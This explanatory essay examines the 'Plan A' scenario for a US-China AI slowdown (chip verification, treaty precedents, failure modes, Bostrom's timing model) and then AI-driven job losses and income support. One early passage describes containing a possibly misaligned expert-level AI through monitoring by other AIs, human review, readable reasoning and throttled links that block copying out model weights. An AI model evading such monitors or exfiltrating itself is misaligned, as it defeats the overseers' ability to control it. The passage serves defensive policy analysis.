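In the scenario, a series of alarming incidents in the late 2020s convinces the American government that it is losing control of AI. The president proposes joint regulation to China, which accepts because it has similar fears and because it is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position. The two countries reach a deal in 2029. Without it, companies would have built superintelligence in 2030, meaning AI far more capable than people at everything.

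Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the scenario's text, describes the main steps:

- The two governments take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones and move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other side can inspect.
- In the early 2030s, companies train better models under a ceiling on capabilities, which both countries raise at the same time.
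- In the mid-2030s, the ceiling stops rising at about the level of the best human experts.
- Around 2040, when researchers are confident that the AIs are fully aligned, governments give them the final say over matters such as launching nuclear weapons. People still decide ordinary policy. Superintelligence comes soon afterwards.

Companies also have to publish all their AI research, though not the weights of their models. The authors expect this to slow the search for better algorithms, since a company that must give away its discoveries has less reason to pay for them. Progress would then come mostly from adding chips, which governments can count. Publication would also let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, so that no single company becomes too powerful. Romeo Dean, one of the authors, has since accepted that most of the slowdown in algorithmic progress would have to come from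 regulators, according to a comment under the AI Futures Project's announcement.

Before the long stop in the mid-2030s, companies have to show that a misaligned model could not escape or do serious damage, but they don't have to prove that their models are aligned. AIs from other companies and countries watch each model, people review anything suspicious, and the models' reasoning stays readable. The data centres' outside connections are also very slow. At 10 kilobytes a second, for example, copying out a ten-terabyte model would take about 32 years. The same connection would carry only about 2,500 tokens of text a second, so this precaution suits a research site much better than one that serves millions of customers.

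Researchers then put these expert-level AIs to work on alignment. The researchers need much stronger evidence before giving an AI final authority over anything, and even stronger evidence before building a superintelligence, because the precautions that contain an expert-level AI would not contain a far smarter one. Alexander thinks people should wait until 2100 if the AIs say they need that long to be sure.

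Plan A is slow only compared with what the AI Futures Project thinks would happen otherwise. Under the plan, the group expects world output to grow roughly 200-fold during the 2030s, an average of about 70% a year. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an 80,000 Hours interview with Kokotajlo, puts growth at roughly 100% a year and the share of Americans in paid work at only 8% by the mid-2030s. Everyone would receive a "citizen's dividend", rising from $25,000 a year in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for a steep fall in prices.

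These figures help make the deal attractive in the story, since other countries join in return for a share of the wealth. If capable agents are a decade away, that wealth won't exist in 2030, and governments would need other reasons to sign. They would also be under less pressure, because the alarming incidents that start the story might not have happened yet.

### Checking without trust

The methods for checking a deal are at very different stages. The estimate of one to two years for data centre equipment comes from Alexander, and the other times in the table are rough guesses.

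| Method | What is ready | Time still needed | How to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | Sales and factory records | About a year of joint auditing | Hide chips before the count or buy them through a front |
| Inspecting data centres | Satellites, and inspectors who can confirm that a site is off | One to two years for equipment that checks a running site | Disguise training as permitted work |
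| Location-reporting hardware | Software for some recent chips | One or two years to make it secure, and about five for older chips to wear out | Disconnect the chip or steal its secret key |
| Matched reductions | Everything, since witnesses are enough | Months to agree on the terms | Give up old chips and keep hidden ones |
| Whistleblowers | Legal protection in a few places | Several years to earn people's trust | Use a small team and watch it closely |

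Counting AI chips is feasible because only a few companies design advanced ones and only a few factories can make them. Inspectors at the factories could record every new chip, and they would find most of the old ones through sales records. The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could find 98.5% of existing chips. If a country had ten million chips, the missing 1.5% would be 150,000, which is more than the 100,000 or so that the largest AI cluster of 2024 had when it opened. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project using the missing chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, which is one reason it doesn't want the delay to last much longer.

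Counting chips without inspectors is much less exact. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates how many chips China has and can obtain, then converts them into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100 chips. The conversion uses peak speed, so it ignores differences in memory and software. Smuggling adds uncertainty. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) examined six and a half months of Chinese procurement contracts and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted American chips, often inside large orders of mixed goods. That is too few to train a frontier model, but buyers could hide larger purchases the same way.

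*Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by the United Nations' scientific advisers, lists the location of computing power among the things governments could verify now or soon. A chip can show roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. A trusted server sends a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key stored inside it, and the server times the round trip. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that replies within *t* milliseconds is at most 100 × *t* kilometres away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem nearer without extracting the key and putting it in another machine. Chips that stop answering are a harder problem, because inspectors would have to treat silence as a reason to visit, and many chips will fall silent because they have broken.

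Inspectors can see a good deal of data center construction in satellite images, although knowing where a chip is doesn't reveal what it is doing. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using images as an independent check on what companies say they are building. A site with 100,000 chips is hard to hide because it needs about 150 megawatts, roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes. Someone evading the agreement could split the chips into a thousand groups, each using about as much power as a supermarket, but training a single model across them would be slow and awkward.

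David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, points out that the tools for checking a running data centre are not ready, so a pause on training today would probably mean switching data centres off. Inspectors could verify a shutdown, but everyone who relies on AI would lose access to it. Better tools would let operators turn the data centres back on, so countries would give up less under a treaty and could sign one more easily.

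*A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system that could be retrofitted to existing sites. Equipment would record the chips' work, and computers that both sides trust would rerun a sample to check whether an approved model produces the same results. If 1% of the records are false, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Sampling cannot catch work that leaves no record, so the system would also compare the recorded work with what the chips could have done, and wipe their memory to remove anything hidden there. In *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, Perrigo (2026) reports that only a small group of engineers is working on this technology. More money could therefore make a large difference, at least until the equipment has to be tested at a real site with a hostile operator.

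Under Plan A, inspectors would start with the easier job, confirming that chips only run finished models, and move on to supervised training later. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against putting nearly all the money and political effort into the easier job. Checking training is technically harder, but it would allow some training to continue. The easier check could also miss illicit training. Models now learn partly by attempting tasks and keeping the attempts that succeed, and most of the computing for this is running a model. A cheat could therefore generate the attempts openly at an approved site and do the rest of the training on hidden chips.

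Toby Ord's example of a much simpler proof is cutting bombers in half in view of the other side. The United States scrapped 365 B-52s under the START treaty and left the pieces in the Arizona desert, where Russian satellites could photograph them. Governments could similarly crush chips in front of each other's inspectors, a few per cent at a time, so that neither side gives up much before the other does. But destroying declared chips makes hidden ones more important. If a country hides 1.5% of its chips and both sides then destroy nine tenths of their declared chips, the hidden ones become about 13% of what that country has left.

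Reports from insiders may be the best way to find a hidden project. Kokotajlo's proposals include protection for whistleblowers, according to Rodriguez and Cox's notes on his interview. If each member of a secret project has a 0.2% chance of reporting it in any year, the chance that somebody reports it within three years is about 95% with 500 staff, but 26% with 50. An engineer in China would take a far greater personal risk than one in California, so other governments would need to offer asylum and money, and show over several years that they keep such promises.

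Companies could begin some of this before any treaty exists. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants them to publish how much computing power goes to customers, to safety and to improving their models, and to let outside auditors verify the figures. In an example from *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a company that agrees to slow down cuts the share used for improving capabilities from 66% to 20%. Dean and Larsen think thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if the company tries to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing, a company that reported 20% might really be using 26%, still far below 66%. The reports would be useful even if capable agents arrived before a treaty, and would give inspectors practice.

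### How long treaties take

In January 2027 the scenario's deal will be two to three years away. Past treaties have taken anything from months to decades.

| | START | New START | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it limits | American and Soviet nuclear weapons | American and Russian nuclear weapons | Chemicals that destroy the ozone layer |
| First talks to signature | 9 years (1982–91) | 11 months (2009–10) | 9 months (1986–87) |
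| Signature to legal force | 3 years 4 months | 10 months | 15 months |
| Legal force to main cuts complete | 7 years | 7 years | 7 years, for CFCs in rich countries |

Negotiators finished New START quickly because they inherited START's definitions and inspection routines, and many of its experts. The Montreal Protocol also built on an earlier agreement, a general convention on the ozone layer that governments had signed in 1985, two months before scientists announced the hole over Antarctica. The protocol's 1987 text set a modest initial target, requiring rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century, and later meetings tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996.

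If serious talks between the US and China began in January 2027 and moved at START's pace, the two countries would sign in early 2036. At New START's pace, they would sign in December 2027. Most of the difference depends on preparation that officials can do without a deal, such as agreeing on what counts as an AI chip, rehearsing an inspection and training the inspectors. The definition of a chip will need updating, but people who have inspected each other's data centres will still be useful in 2035. Each treaty took seven years to carry out its main cuts, and an AI agreement would have to be carried out much faster. That may be possible, because switching off a data centre is much easier than dismantling a missile.

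Not knowing how to check a deal can limit what it covers for decades. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) draws a warning for AI from the talks on banning nuclear tests in early 1963. The United States wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviet Union offered three. They could not agree, so that summer they banned only tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance. Both continued testing underground. Governments did not sign a complete ban until 1996, and it still has not come into force.

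An AI treaty might begin with the largest data centres and leave the rest for later. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds that some agreements are practical to check, but that detailed rules on AI in mobile weapons would face severe political barriers. Starting with what is easy to check would be reasonable, provided that dangerous work doesn't move somewhere else, as nuclear testing did.

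### How the plan could fail

Plan A expects the deal to end eventually. Alexander cites the START treaties, which lasted about three decades before the last one expired in February 2026, and the Iran nuclear deal, which the United States left a little over two years after it took effect. A reader of Plan A argued that a deal would be unstable even if both countries feared AI, because each would still gain power by secretly going a little further than the other. If they feared AI more, the reader said, they would agree on a lower limit but have the same reason to cheat. The reply under the announcement was that countries sometimes keep their word even when they would gain by cheating. That is true, but when the gain is so large, a deal has to rely mainly on checking.

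Plan A also relies on "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each country builds its newest data centres where the other could destroy them. A country that broke the deal would then lose the chips it needed to win the race. The essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* says the plan has no proper way to settle disputes before one side starts destroying the other's chips, and asks whether it amounts to "a regularly scheduled Cuban Missile Crisis". This omission seems serious, since inspectors will often find harmless things that look suspicious. Negotiators could add smaller penalties, such as extra inspections or a temporary stop to chip deliveries, and name a body that decides when to use them.

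A failed pause could be worse than no pause because, as *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* explains, it could use up political support and leave more computing power for a faster race afterwards. If the number of chips doubled every year during a three-year freeze on training, companies would restart with eight times as many.

One critic would avoid this by destroying the chip factories and the machines that equip them, so that a renewed race would take 10 to 20 years to start. The AI Futures Project replied that this might be as good as Plan A or better, but that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more in a world with few other chips. According to *Executive summary*, a reader's account that quotes the plan, the plan's authors think a complete stop becomes more attractive the longer a deal is likely to last, and less attractive if studying better AIs early on would make people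 safer.

Small laboratories could undermine either version by finding ways to train models with fewer chips. Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 chips to train today. If better algorithms halve that number every year, it will take about 100 after ten years, which a university could own. If regulation makes algorithms improve at half that speed, it will take about 3,100, which inspectors would have some chance of finding. Jared Kaplan reports that better algorithms have driven most of the recent progress, which makes this the most worrying objection to a long delay. One defender of the plan guesses that about 90% of progress in algorithms depends on large amounts of computing. If so, limiting chips would slow that progress too.

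Another reader doubts that officials could keep up with new techniques. In his example, an Indian company publishes a vague description of one, and American regulators take months to notice that the company's models have become more capable. By then, rivals have copied the technique. The American agency has only 200 staff, some of whom joined to deal with other complaints about AI, and the president is busy with a war. The reader doubts that such a system could slow algorithmic progress by more than half, and he trusts governments much more to control physical objects such as chips. His example is a good argument for giving regulators several years to expand before they have to enforce a treaty.

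Enforcement could also concentrate power. In Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, Alexander responds to the fear that chip controls would lead to intrusive policing. He expects them to raise chip prices by perhaps a few per cent, while the price of a given amount of computing falls by 30% a year. That fall would offset a 5% increase in less than two months. His argument addresses the cost to buyers better than it addresses the power of the two governments, which would decide who may buy advanced chips. Alexander describes other countries in the deal as "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers". A commenter on the launch post adds that a frightened American government might take over the AI companies, and says he could not find this possibility in the scenario.

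China's leaders may have reasons of their own to refuse the plan. One reader argued that it would make Chinese citizens much richer but weaken Xi Jinping and the people around him. The reply was that losing the race to America would be far more dangerous for them, but that they seem to regard AI as just an important economic and military technology. Leaders who see AI that way may not feel that they are in such danger.

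### What a delay costs people now alive

About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did much to make the dangers of AI widely known, thinks discussions of a pause give too little weight to these deaths. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

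His simplest model considers only people who are alive today. Without superintelligence, they live another 40 years on average. With it, medicine keeps everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that superintelligence kills everyone, launching it raises life expectancy when

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97%. The threshold depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised the remaining 40 years only to 60, it would fall to 33%.

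Few people want to choose between launching at once and never launching, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting while research reduces the risk. A simplified version shows how this works. An average of 40 remaining years means that about 2.5% of people die each year. Suppose research removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk annually. Waiting another year then improves a person's chance of living to see the launch and surviving it if

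0.975 × (1 − 0.9x) > 1 − x

which holds when *x* is above about 20%. Starting from a risk of 50%, the best delay is nine years. If research halves the risk every year, four years is enough. If it removes only 1% of the risk a year, waiting achieves so little that launching immediately is better. Bostrom's fuller model has the same pattern, and the best delay in it is usually less than ten years unless the risk is very high and safety research is slow.

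One objection to Bostrom's calculation is that it leaves out everyone who might live later. He acknowledges this and plans to cover them in future work. In 2003 he showed that if future generations count equally, even a very long delay can be worthwhile when it makes extinction less likely. A parent might also reject a gamble with a 90% chance of killing their children, even if it raised average life expectancy.

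The other reply comes from Plan A, a scenario in which expert-level AIs are already curing diseases in the mid-2030s. Most of the harm Bostrom attributes to waiting is deaths that superintelligence would have prevented. If the AIs in Plan A halved the death rate during the wait, the best delay in the simplified model would rise from nine years to fifteen. The two proposals also overlap. For many versions of his model, Bostrom recommends moving quickly to human-level AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Plan A also stops near the human level, but gets there more slowly and stays there longer. Bostrom also warns that a badly run pause could do more harm than good, which is consistent with Plan A.

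### Diplomacy at the end of 2026

The US and China have held one official round of talks on AI safety, in Geneva in 2024, and it achieved little. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy experts who wanted the US to lift its export controls on chips. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, Thorbecke (2026) reported in September that the two governments had said they would resume talks after a two-year break.

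That month the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies made new commitments about a slowdown, which Atlantic Council experts assessed in *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026). Worries about catastrophe had also put AI at the top of the agenda for the next meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026), whose full title adds that readers shouldn't rule them out either.

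The agreement that followed was much weaker than Plan A. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web reported that they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The alerts could still help, because governments that exchange warnings get used to dealing with each other's technical staff.

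Two weeks later the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, called on countries to develop a global framework, backed by independent oversight, for managing AI risks within a year. Al Jazeera reported the deadline as November 2027. New START took about 11 months from first talks to signature, but its negotiators could use the earlier START treaty as a model. The two governments that own most of the world's AI chips have not yet agreed on what they would count.

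## Workers, training and income support

Workers could have a decade of slow change even if governments never agree to a slowdown, because firms may take years to adopt agents that already work. That time matters to workers even if AI ends up doing the same jobs it would have done without the delay.

Suppose AI will eventually cut an occupation of 100,000 people by 22%. Spread over ten years, that is a fall of about 2.5% a year. Over two years, it is about 12% a year. In a normal year, 2,500 of these people retire and 5,000 move to other work, so employers hire 7,500 replacements. In the slow case, employers need about 2,500 fewer people in the first year, so they hire 5,000 and lay nobody off. In the fast case, they need nearly 12,000 fewer, and even if they hire nobody, they have to lay off more than 4,000. (The numbers of leavers are invented, and fewer people would leave by choice if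 other occupations were shrinking too.)

Even in the slow case, a third of the openings disappear. This mostly harms young people who would have entered the occupation, and layoff counts don't include them.

### How speed does its damage

Colleges and training centres have a limited number of teachers and places. In Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, the number of workers who complete retraining each year is

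Z × (1 − e^(−rU/Z))

where Z is the most the system can handle in a year, U is the number of displaced workers in it, and r is the rate at which they would finish if there were no queue. Take a system that can handle 100,000 people a year, with courses that last a year on average. With 50,000 people in it, they finish at a rate of about 39,000 a year, or 79% of them. With 300,000, they finish at about 95,000 a year, which is only 32%. Some of those who face a long wait give up and move to early retirement or disability benefits.

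Levy Yeyati compares two paths to the same final level of automation. Adoption takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its final level on the slow path, and 4.4 years on the fast one. On the slow path, 8% of displaced workers leave the labour force permanently, compared with 26% on the fast path. Levy Yeyati calculates the 26% assuming that training capacity stays at the level needed for the slow path's busiest year, so a government that expanded capacity in time could lower that share. At the peak of the slow transition, each extra layoff costs the other people in the queue for training a combined 1.29 years of average earnings. The fast path brings the benefits of AI sooner, but it makes society better off only if AI raises labour productivity by at least 7.2%.

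In *Optimal Gradualism*, Lehr and Restrepo (2024) ask whether governments should slow automation. They model the economy as a set of islands, each standing for a kind of job. A new technology arrives on some islands and gets cheaper every year, which lowers wages there and raises them everywhere else. Workers have no insurance against its arrival and leave the affected islands at a constant rate α, so the share remaining after t years is e^(−αt). In the long run, wages are higher for everyone.

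Lehr and Restrepo estimate from American data on routine jobs that workers leave the affected jobs at a rate of 2.7% a year. At that rate, 95% are still in those jobs after two years and 76% after ten. Their incomes fall by 12% between 1985 and 2000 and recover only by 2025. Lehr and Restrepo calculate that the best response would have been a tax of 7.5–10% on automation technology from 1985 to 1995, phased out afterwards. This would have eliminated these workers' losses.

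Yet Lehr and Restrepo find no benefit from slower invention. A modest tax mostly stops firms from automating jobs where they would save very little, so it protects wages while reducing output only slightly. Slower invention also delays the machines that would save a great deal. *Inefficient Automation* (Beraja and Zorzi, 2022) supports delay more strongly. It finds that governments should slow automation even if they care only about efficiency, and estimates a welfare gain of 4%. Much of the case depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow enough to get through the transition. Lehr and Restrepo's tax also slows adoption, so the two results are fairly close. For workers, slow adoption of good technology may therefore be better than a decade in which the technology itself stays poor.

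Workers need longer to move into new jobs when the work is less familiar. *Fast and Slow Technological Transitions* (Adão, Beraja and Pandalai-Nayar, 2024) compares American men's jobs after the manufacturing innovations of the early 1900s and after the spread of computing from 1980. Employment in manufacturing-intensive occupations grew quickly after 1900, and older and younger workers moved into them to a similar extent. In computing-intensive occupations, relative wages rose between 1980 and 2000, but relative employment grew only after 2000, and entirely through younger workers. The paper attributes much of the difference to skills, since older workers' jobs resembled the growing occupations more closely in 1900 than in 1980.

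In one economic model, successive generations of workers choose their skills when young and find it harder to change later. If older workers can switch more easily, the welfare loss from slow adjustment falls by a third. If AI mostly creates jobs that laid-off accountants and programmers already partly know how to do, a decade could be plenty of time. If the new jobs need very different skills, adjustment depends on new workers entering the workforce, and with 40-year careers, only about a quarter of the workforce is replaced in ten years.

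Jobs could disappear suddenly even if AI improves slowly. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026) models an economy in which some firms employ only people and others use only machines. A small improvement in AI can then put all the human-only firms out of business at once. Where people and machines work in the same firms, jobs can disappear more gradually.

### Whether to tax automation

*Optimal Gradualism* recommends a tax to protect workers' incomes, but firms may also automate more than is good for them as a group. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models how this can happen when firms share customers. Suppose a firm saves $10,000 a year by automating a job, but the worker who loses it spends $6,000 less on the industry's products. With ten equal firms, the one that automates loses only $600 in sales. It gains $9,400, but the ten firms together gain only $4,000. In the model, where each further job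 is harder to automate, the firms automate more than twice as many jobs as would be best for them jointly. The problem disappears if laid-off workers find equally well-paid work, but in the past they mostly haven't.

Existing taxes may make this worse. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that the American system taxes labour too heavily relative to capital, which leads firms to replace people with machines that are barely more productive. They find that lower taxes on labour, or an automation tax combined with lower taxes on other capital, would raise employment much more than the capital tax cuts of 2000 to 2018 did.

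Advisor Perspectives' *Taxing Artificial Intelligence Would Be a Big Mistake* (2026) makes the usual objection, that higher productivity raises living standards and that trying to hold AI back is the wrong answer. A temporary tax of 7.5% would not hold AI back much, but it would be hard to apply. The same agent can replace one bookkeeper and make another twice as productive, and tax inspectors would have to tell which it had done. Cutting taxes on wages avoids that difficulty, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue.

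### Jobs at the end of 2026

American employers are hiring very few people but not laying many off. They cut 6,000 jobs in November, when economists had expected a gain of 90,000 (PBS News, *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November*, 2026). Unemployment fell to 4.0% because the labour force shrank by about 178,000 people, according to Rainey's *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (2026). The labour force had shrunk by a million over the year.

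Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) points out that this count leaves out hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave. In June, the bank's own model put the net loss from AI at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries. The count could also be too high, because some companies may blame AI for cuts they wanted to make anyway. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoffs, recorded 38,579 announced cuts blamed on AI in May and only 1,265 in October. This 97% drop is too large to reflect a change in AI's usefulness, so the figures depend heavily on what companies choose to announce.

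AI has also created work. Goldman estimates that construction jobs tied to data centres are 319,000 above their normal trend, though these jobs end when the buildings are finished.

People who lose their jobs to AI seem to have a harder time than other laid-off workers. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* that people who have lost AI-exposed jobs since 2025 needed roughly an extra month to find work and were about ten percentage points more likely to be unemployed a year later. Returning to full-time work took about five weeks longer for those aged 35 and over, and three weeks longer for younger people. Goldman found similar effects in earlier waves of automation, when workers who had spent less time in their old jobs recovered better, probably because their skills were easier to use elsewhere.

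The strongest sign of an effect is among people starting their careers. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses records from the payroll company ADP covering 3.5 to 5 million employees a month. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds fell by about 11% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in less exposed ones. Employment of young people in the exposed occupations is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap. The shortfall comes mainly from reduced hiring, as in the slow case above, and is concentrated where people use AI to do tasks for them rather than to help with them.

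Economists disagree about how much of this AI caused. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a review from a Stanford economics institute, lists several other explanations:

- The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and two studies found that hiring in exposed occupations started falling after that but before ChatGPT existed.
- Remote work makes it harder to train beginners, so firms that adopted it may prefer experienced people.
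- Unemployment has risen slightly more since 2022 among the workers least exposed to AI than among the most exposed, by 0.85 percentage points against 0.77.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues don't claim to have shown a cause. They found that the gap shrinks when they account for education, that some of the divergence began before ChatGPT, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys. But interest rates can't easily explain why the gap widened from 15% in July 2025 to 19% a year later, long after rates had peaked. In an earlier version of the study, which used more controls, the declines became noticeable only in 2024. So AI probably explains little of the early fall and a fair amount of the recent one.

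AI's overall effect on employment is small for now. Richardson's *Canaries Dashboard* reports that employment in occupations highly exposed to AI grew by 0.1% in the year to July, compared with 1.1% in the least exposed. Goldman's economists expect little change in 2027 and more displacement after that, according to Cameron's *AI Layoff Fears Linger Despite Data Center Revolt*.

### Training for a particular industry

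The best evidence for training comes from programmes that prepare people for jobs in one industry with plenty of vacancies. They work closely with local employers, screen applicants, teach a skill that leads to a recognised certificate, and help people find a job and keep it. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Katz, Roth and colleagues, 2021) reviewed four randomised evaluations. Researchers drew lots among applicants who had passed the screening, then compared the earnings of those who got a place with those who didn't.

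Three of the results have unusually long or detailed follow-ups. The long-run figures come from two Arnold Ventures publications, *Evidence Summary for Per Scholas Employment/Training Program for Low-Income Workers* (2025) and *Project QUEST* (2024). Arnold Ventures, a philanthropy, also paid for some of the follow-ups.

| Programme | Work it prepares people for | Length of training | Cost per person | Gain in yearly earnings |
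|---|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance, pooled across four providers | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport and environmental clean-up | 2 to 32 weeks | $5,200–$6,700 in 2013 prices | 14% in year 2 and 11% in years 5–6 |
| Per Scholas in New York, one of the four | IT support | 15 weeks | $8,000 in 2025 prices | 14–15% in years 7–8 and 5–6% in years 9–10 |
| Project QUEST in San Antonio | Nursing and other health care | 23 months on average | $14,400 in 2022 prices | 15–20% in years 9–14 |

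(The gains for Per Scholas in years 9–10 and for Project QUEST in years 13–14 are small enough, relative to the samples, that they could be due to chance.)

Trainees earned more mostly because they got better jobs, not because more of them were in work. WorkAdvance more than doubled the share of trainees working in the target industries. Employers rarely pay for this kind of training because a rival can hire the worker as soon as the course ends.

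The programmes are harder to copy than their costs suggest. One of the four WorkAdvance providers had little effect on earnings, and the most experienced provider had the largest effect. MDRC's *Long-Term Effects of a Sectoral Advancement Strategy* reports that benefits exceeded costs at all four sites, but warns that not every such programme will raise earnings. In San Antonio, Project QUEST is now one of four contractors in Ready to Work, a much larger taxpayer-funded scheme that has had difficulties, according to the San Antonio Report. Good providers need years to get to know employers and learn which applicants to accept, and funding that arrives later can't shorten that time much.

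The people in these trials also differ from those whom agents are likely to displace. Most participants had low incomes and no job when they applied, so a certificate could move them into better-paid work. A 50-year-old accountant who retrains as a nurse may take a large pay cut even if the course works perfectly. The target industry matters too, because agents may soon do much of the IT support work that Per Scholas trained people for, while the nursing jobs that QUEST trained people for look safer for now.

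General retraining, where laid-off workers get money for a course of their choice, has a mixed record. In 2017 Kenneth Fortson and colleagues published a large randomised evaluation of the main American programme. One-to-one help from employment staff raised earnings, but adding money for training produced no further gain within 30 months. That may be too short to judge the longer courses, but the result still suggests that governments should hire good advisers before they fund more training.

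Rapid job losses would overwhelm any of these programmes. Suppose 1% of America's 160 million workers needed a 15-week course every year. If each instructor can teach three classes of 20 a year, that would take about 27,000 instructors. If 5% of workers needed a course, the programmes would need about 133,000 instructors, many with the same skills that employers were competing for. AI tutors could replace some of the teaching, but employers would still have to offer jobs to the eight million people who took the course each year.

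### Wage insurance and unemployment benefits

Wage insurance helps people who find a new job at lower pay. The American scheme for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition paid those aged 50 and over half the difference between their old and new wages, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone who went from $48,000 a year to $40,000 would get $4,000 a year. Benjamin Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive compared workers on either side of the age limit. Those who qualified went back to work sooner and earned more in total over the following years. The researchers estimate that the scheme paid for itself through higher taxes and lower benefits.

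A Canadian trial in the 1990s was less encouraging. It covered 75% of the loss for up to two years, but only slightly raised the share of displaced workers who quickly found full-time jobs. The two schemes covered different people in different labour markets, so it is hard to say what a version for AI would achieve. Finding out would at least be cheap. If a million people each lost $10,000 a year, paying half would cost $5 billion a year. The old American scheme closed to new applicants in 2022, but Congress could revive its rules without the requirement to show that imports caused the layoff. Proving that AI caused a layoff would be even harder, so the simplest version would cover everyone who loses a long-held job.

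Most American states pay unemployment insurance for up to 26 weeks, which is short for someone who has to change occupation. Levy Yeyati cites studies of past extensions that found little effect on how quickly people got jobs. The extensions did keep people from leaving the labour force, which is the damage that grows on his fast path. If benefits average $450 a week, keeping a million people on them for another year costs about $23 billion.

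In a recession, Congress usually has to vote for long extensions of unemployment benefits, and these have sometimes lapsed while unemployment was still high. The US also has an automatic extension, which avoids this problem, but it works much better in a sudden recession than when unemployment rises slowly over a decade. Under a rule that many states can use, benefits last 13 weeks longer when unemployment reaches 6.5% and is at least 10% higher than in the same period of either of the previous two years. If AI pushed unemployment up from 4% by a quarter of a point every year, it would reach 6.5% after ten years. But it would have been 6% two years earlier, so the increase would be only 8%, too small to trigger the extension.

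The unemployment rate also ignores people who have stopped looking for work. If four people in a labour force of 100 are unemployed and two stop looking, the rate falls from 4% to about 2% although nobody has found a job. November's figures moved in this direction. A better rule would extend benefits when the share of people aged 25 to 54 in work falls below a fixed level, with no comparison to recent years. The age range would leave out most early retirement, and the fixed level would prevent the extension from ending just because high unemployment had become normal.

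Graduates who have never been hired usually don't qualify for any of this because they have no work record, yet they are the group with the clearest losses so far. Governments could pay employers part of a beginner's wage or support apprenticeships. In the payroll data, experienced workers are doing best in jobs that rely on knowledge gained through practice, and future workers can gain it only if someone hires them.

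Passing a law can take months, but building a system that can pay benefits well takes longer. In 2020 Congress added a flat $600 a week to everyone's unemployment benefits, partly because many states' old computer systems could not work out a percentage of each person's wages. Some people received more than they had earned at work, and others waited months for any payment. Modern systems would be useful in the next ordinary recession, even if capable AI agents are still years away.

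### Income when there is little paid work

Wage insurance and retraining help only if there are jobs to go to. In the *AI 2040* scenario, where few people still have paid work, a citizen's dividend replaces wages. Even a much smaller dividend of $1,000 a month for every American adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, roughly a tenth of the country's output.

In a randomised trial reported in 2024, Eva Vivalt and colleagues gave a thousand people with low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and gave a comparison group $50 a month. Those who received the larger payments worked about 1.3 hours a week less than the comparison group. That is a modest loss of labour if their work is still needed, and it would hardly matter otherwise. But the trial can't show what happens to prices, politics or people's sense of purpose when a whole country lives on such payments.

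Raising the money for income support may be harder than distributing it. Income and payroll taxes supply more than four fifths of American federal revenue, and most of that comes from wages. If 70% of revenue depends on wages and total pay falls by half, the government loses 35% of its revenue just as far more people need help. Cutting taxes on labour would slow automation and reduce this dependence, but the government would have to replace the lost revenue immediately.

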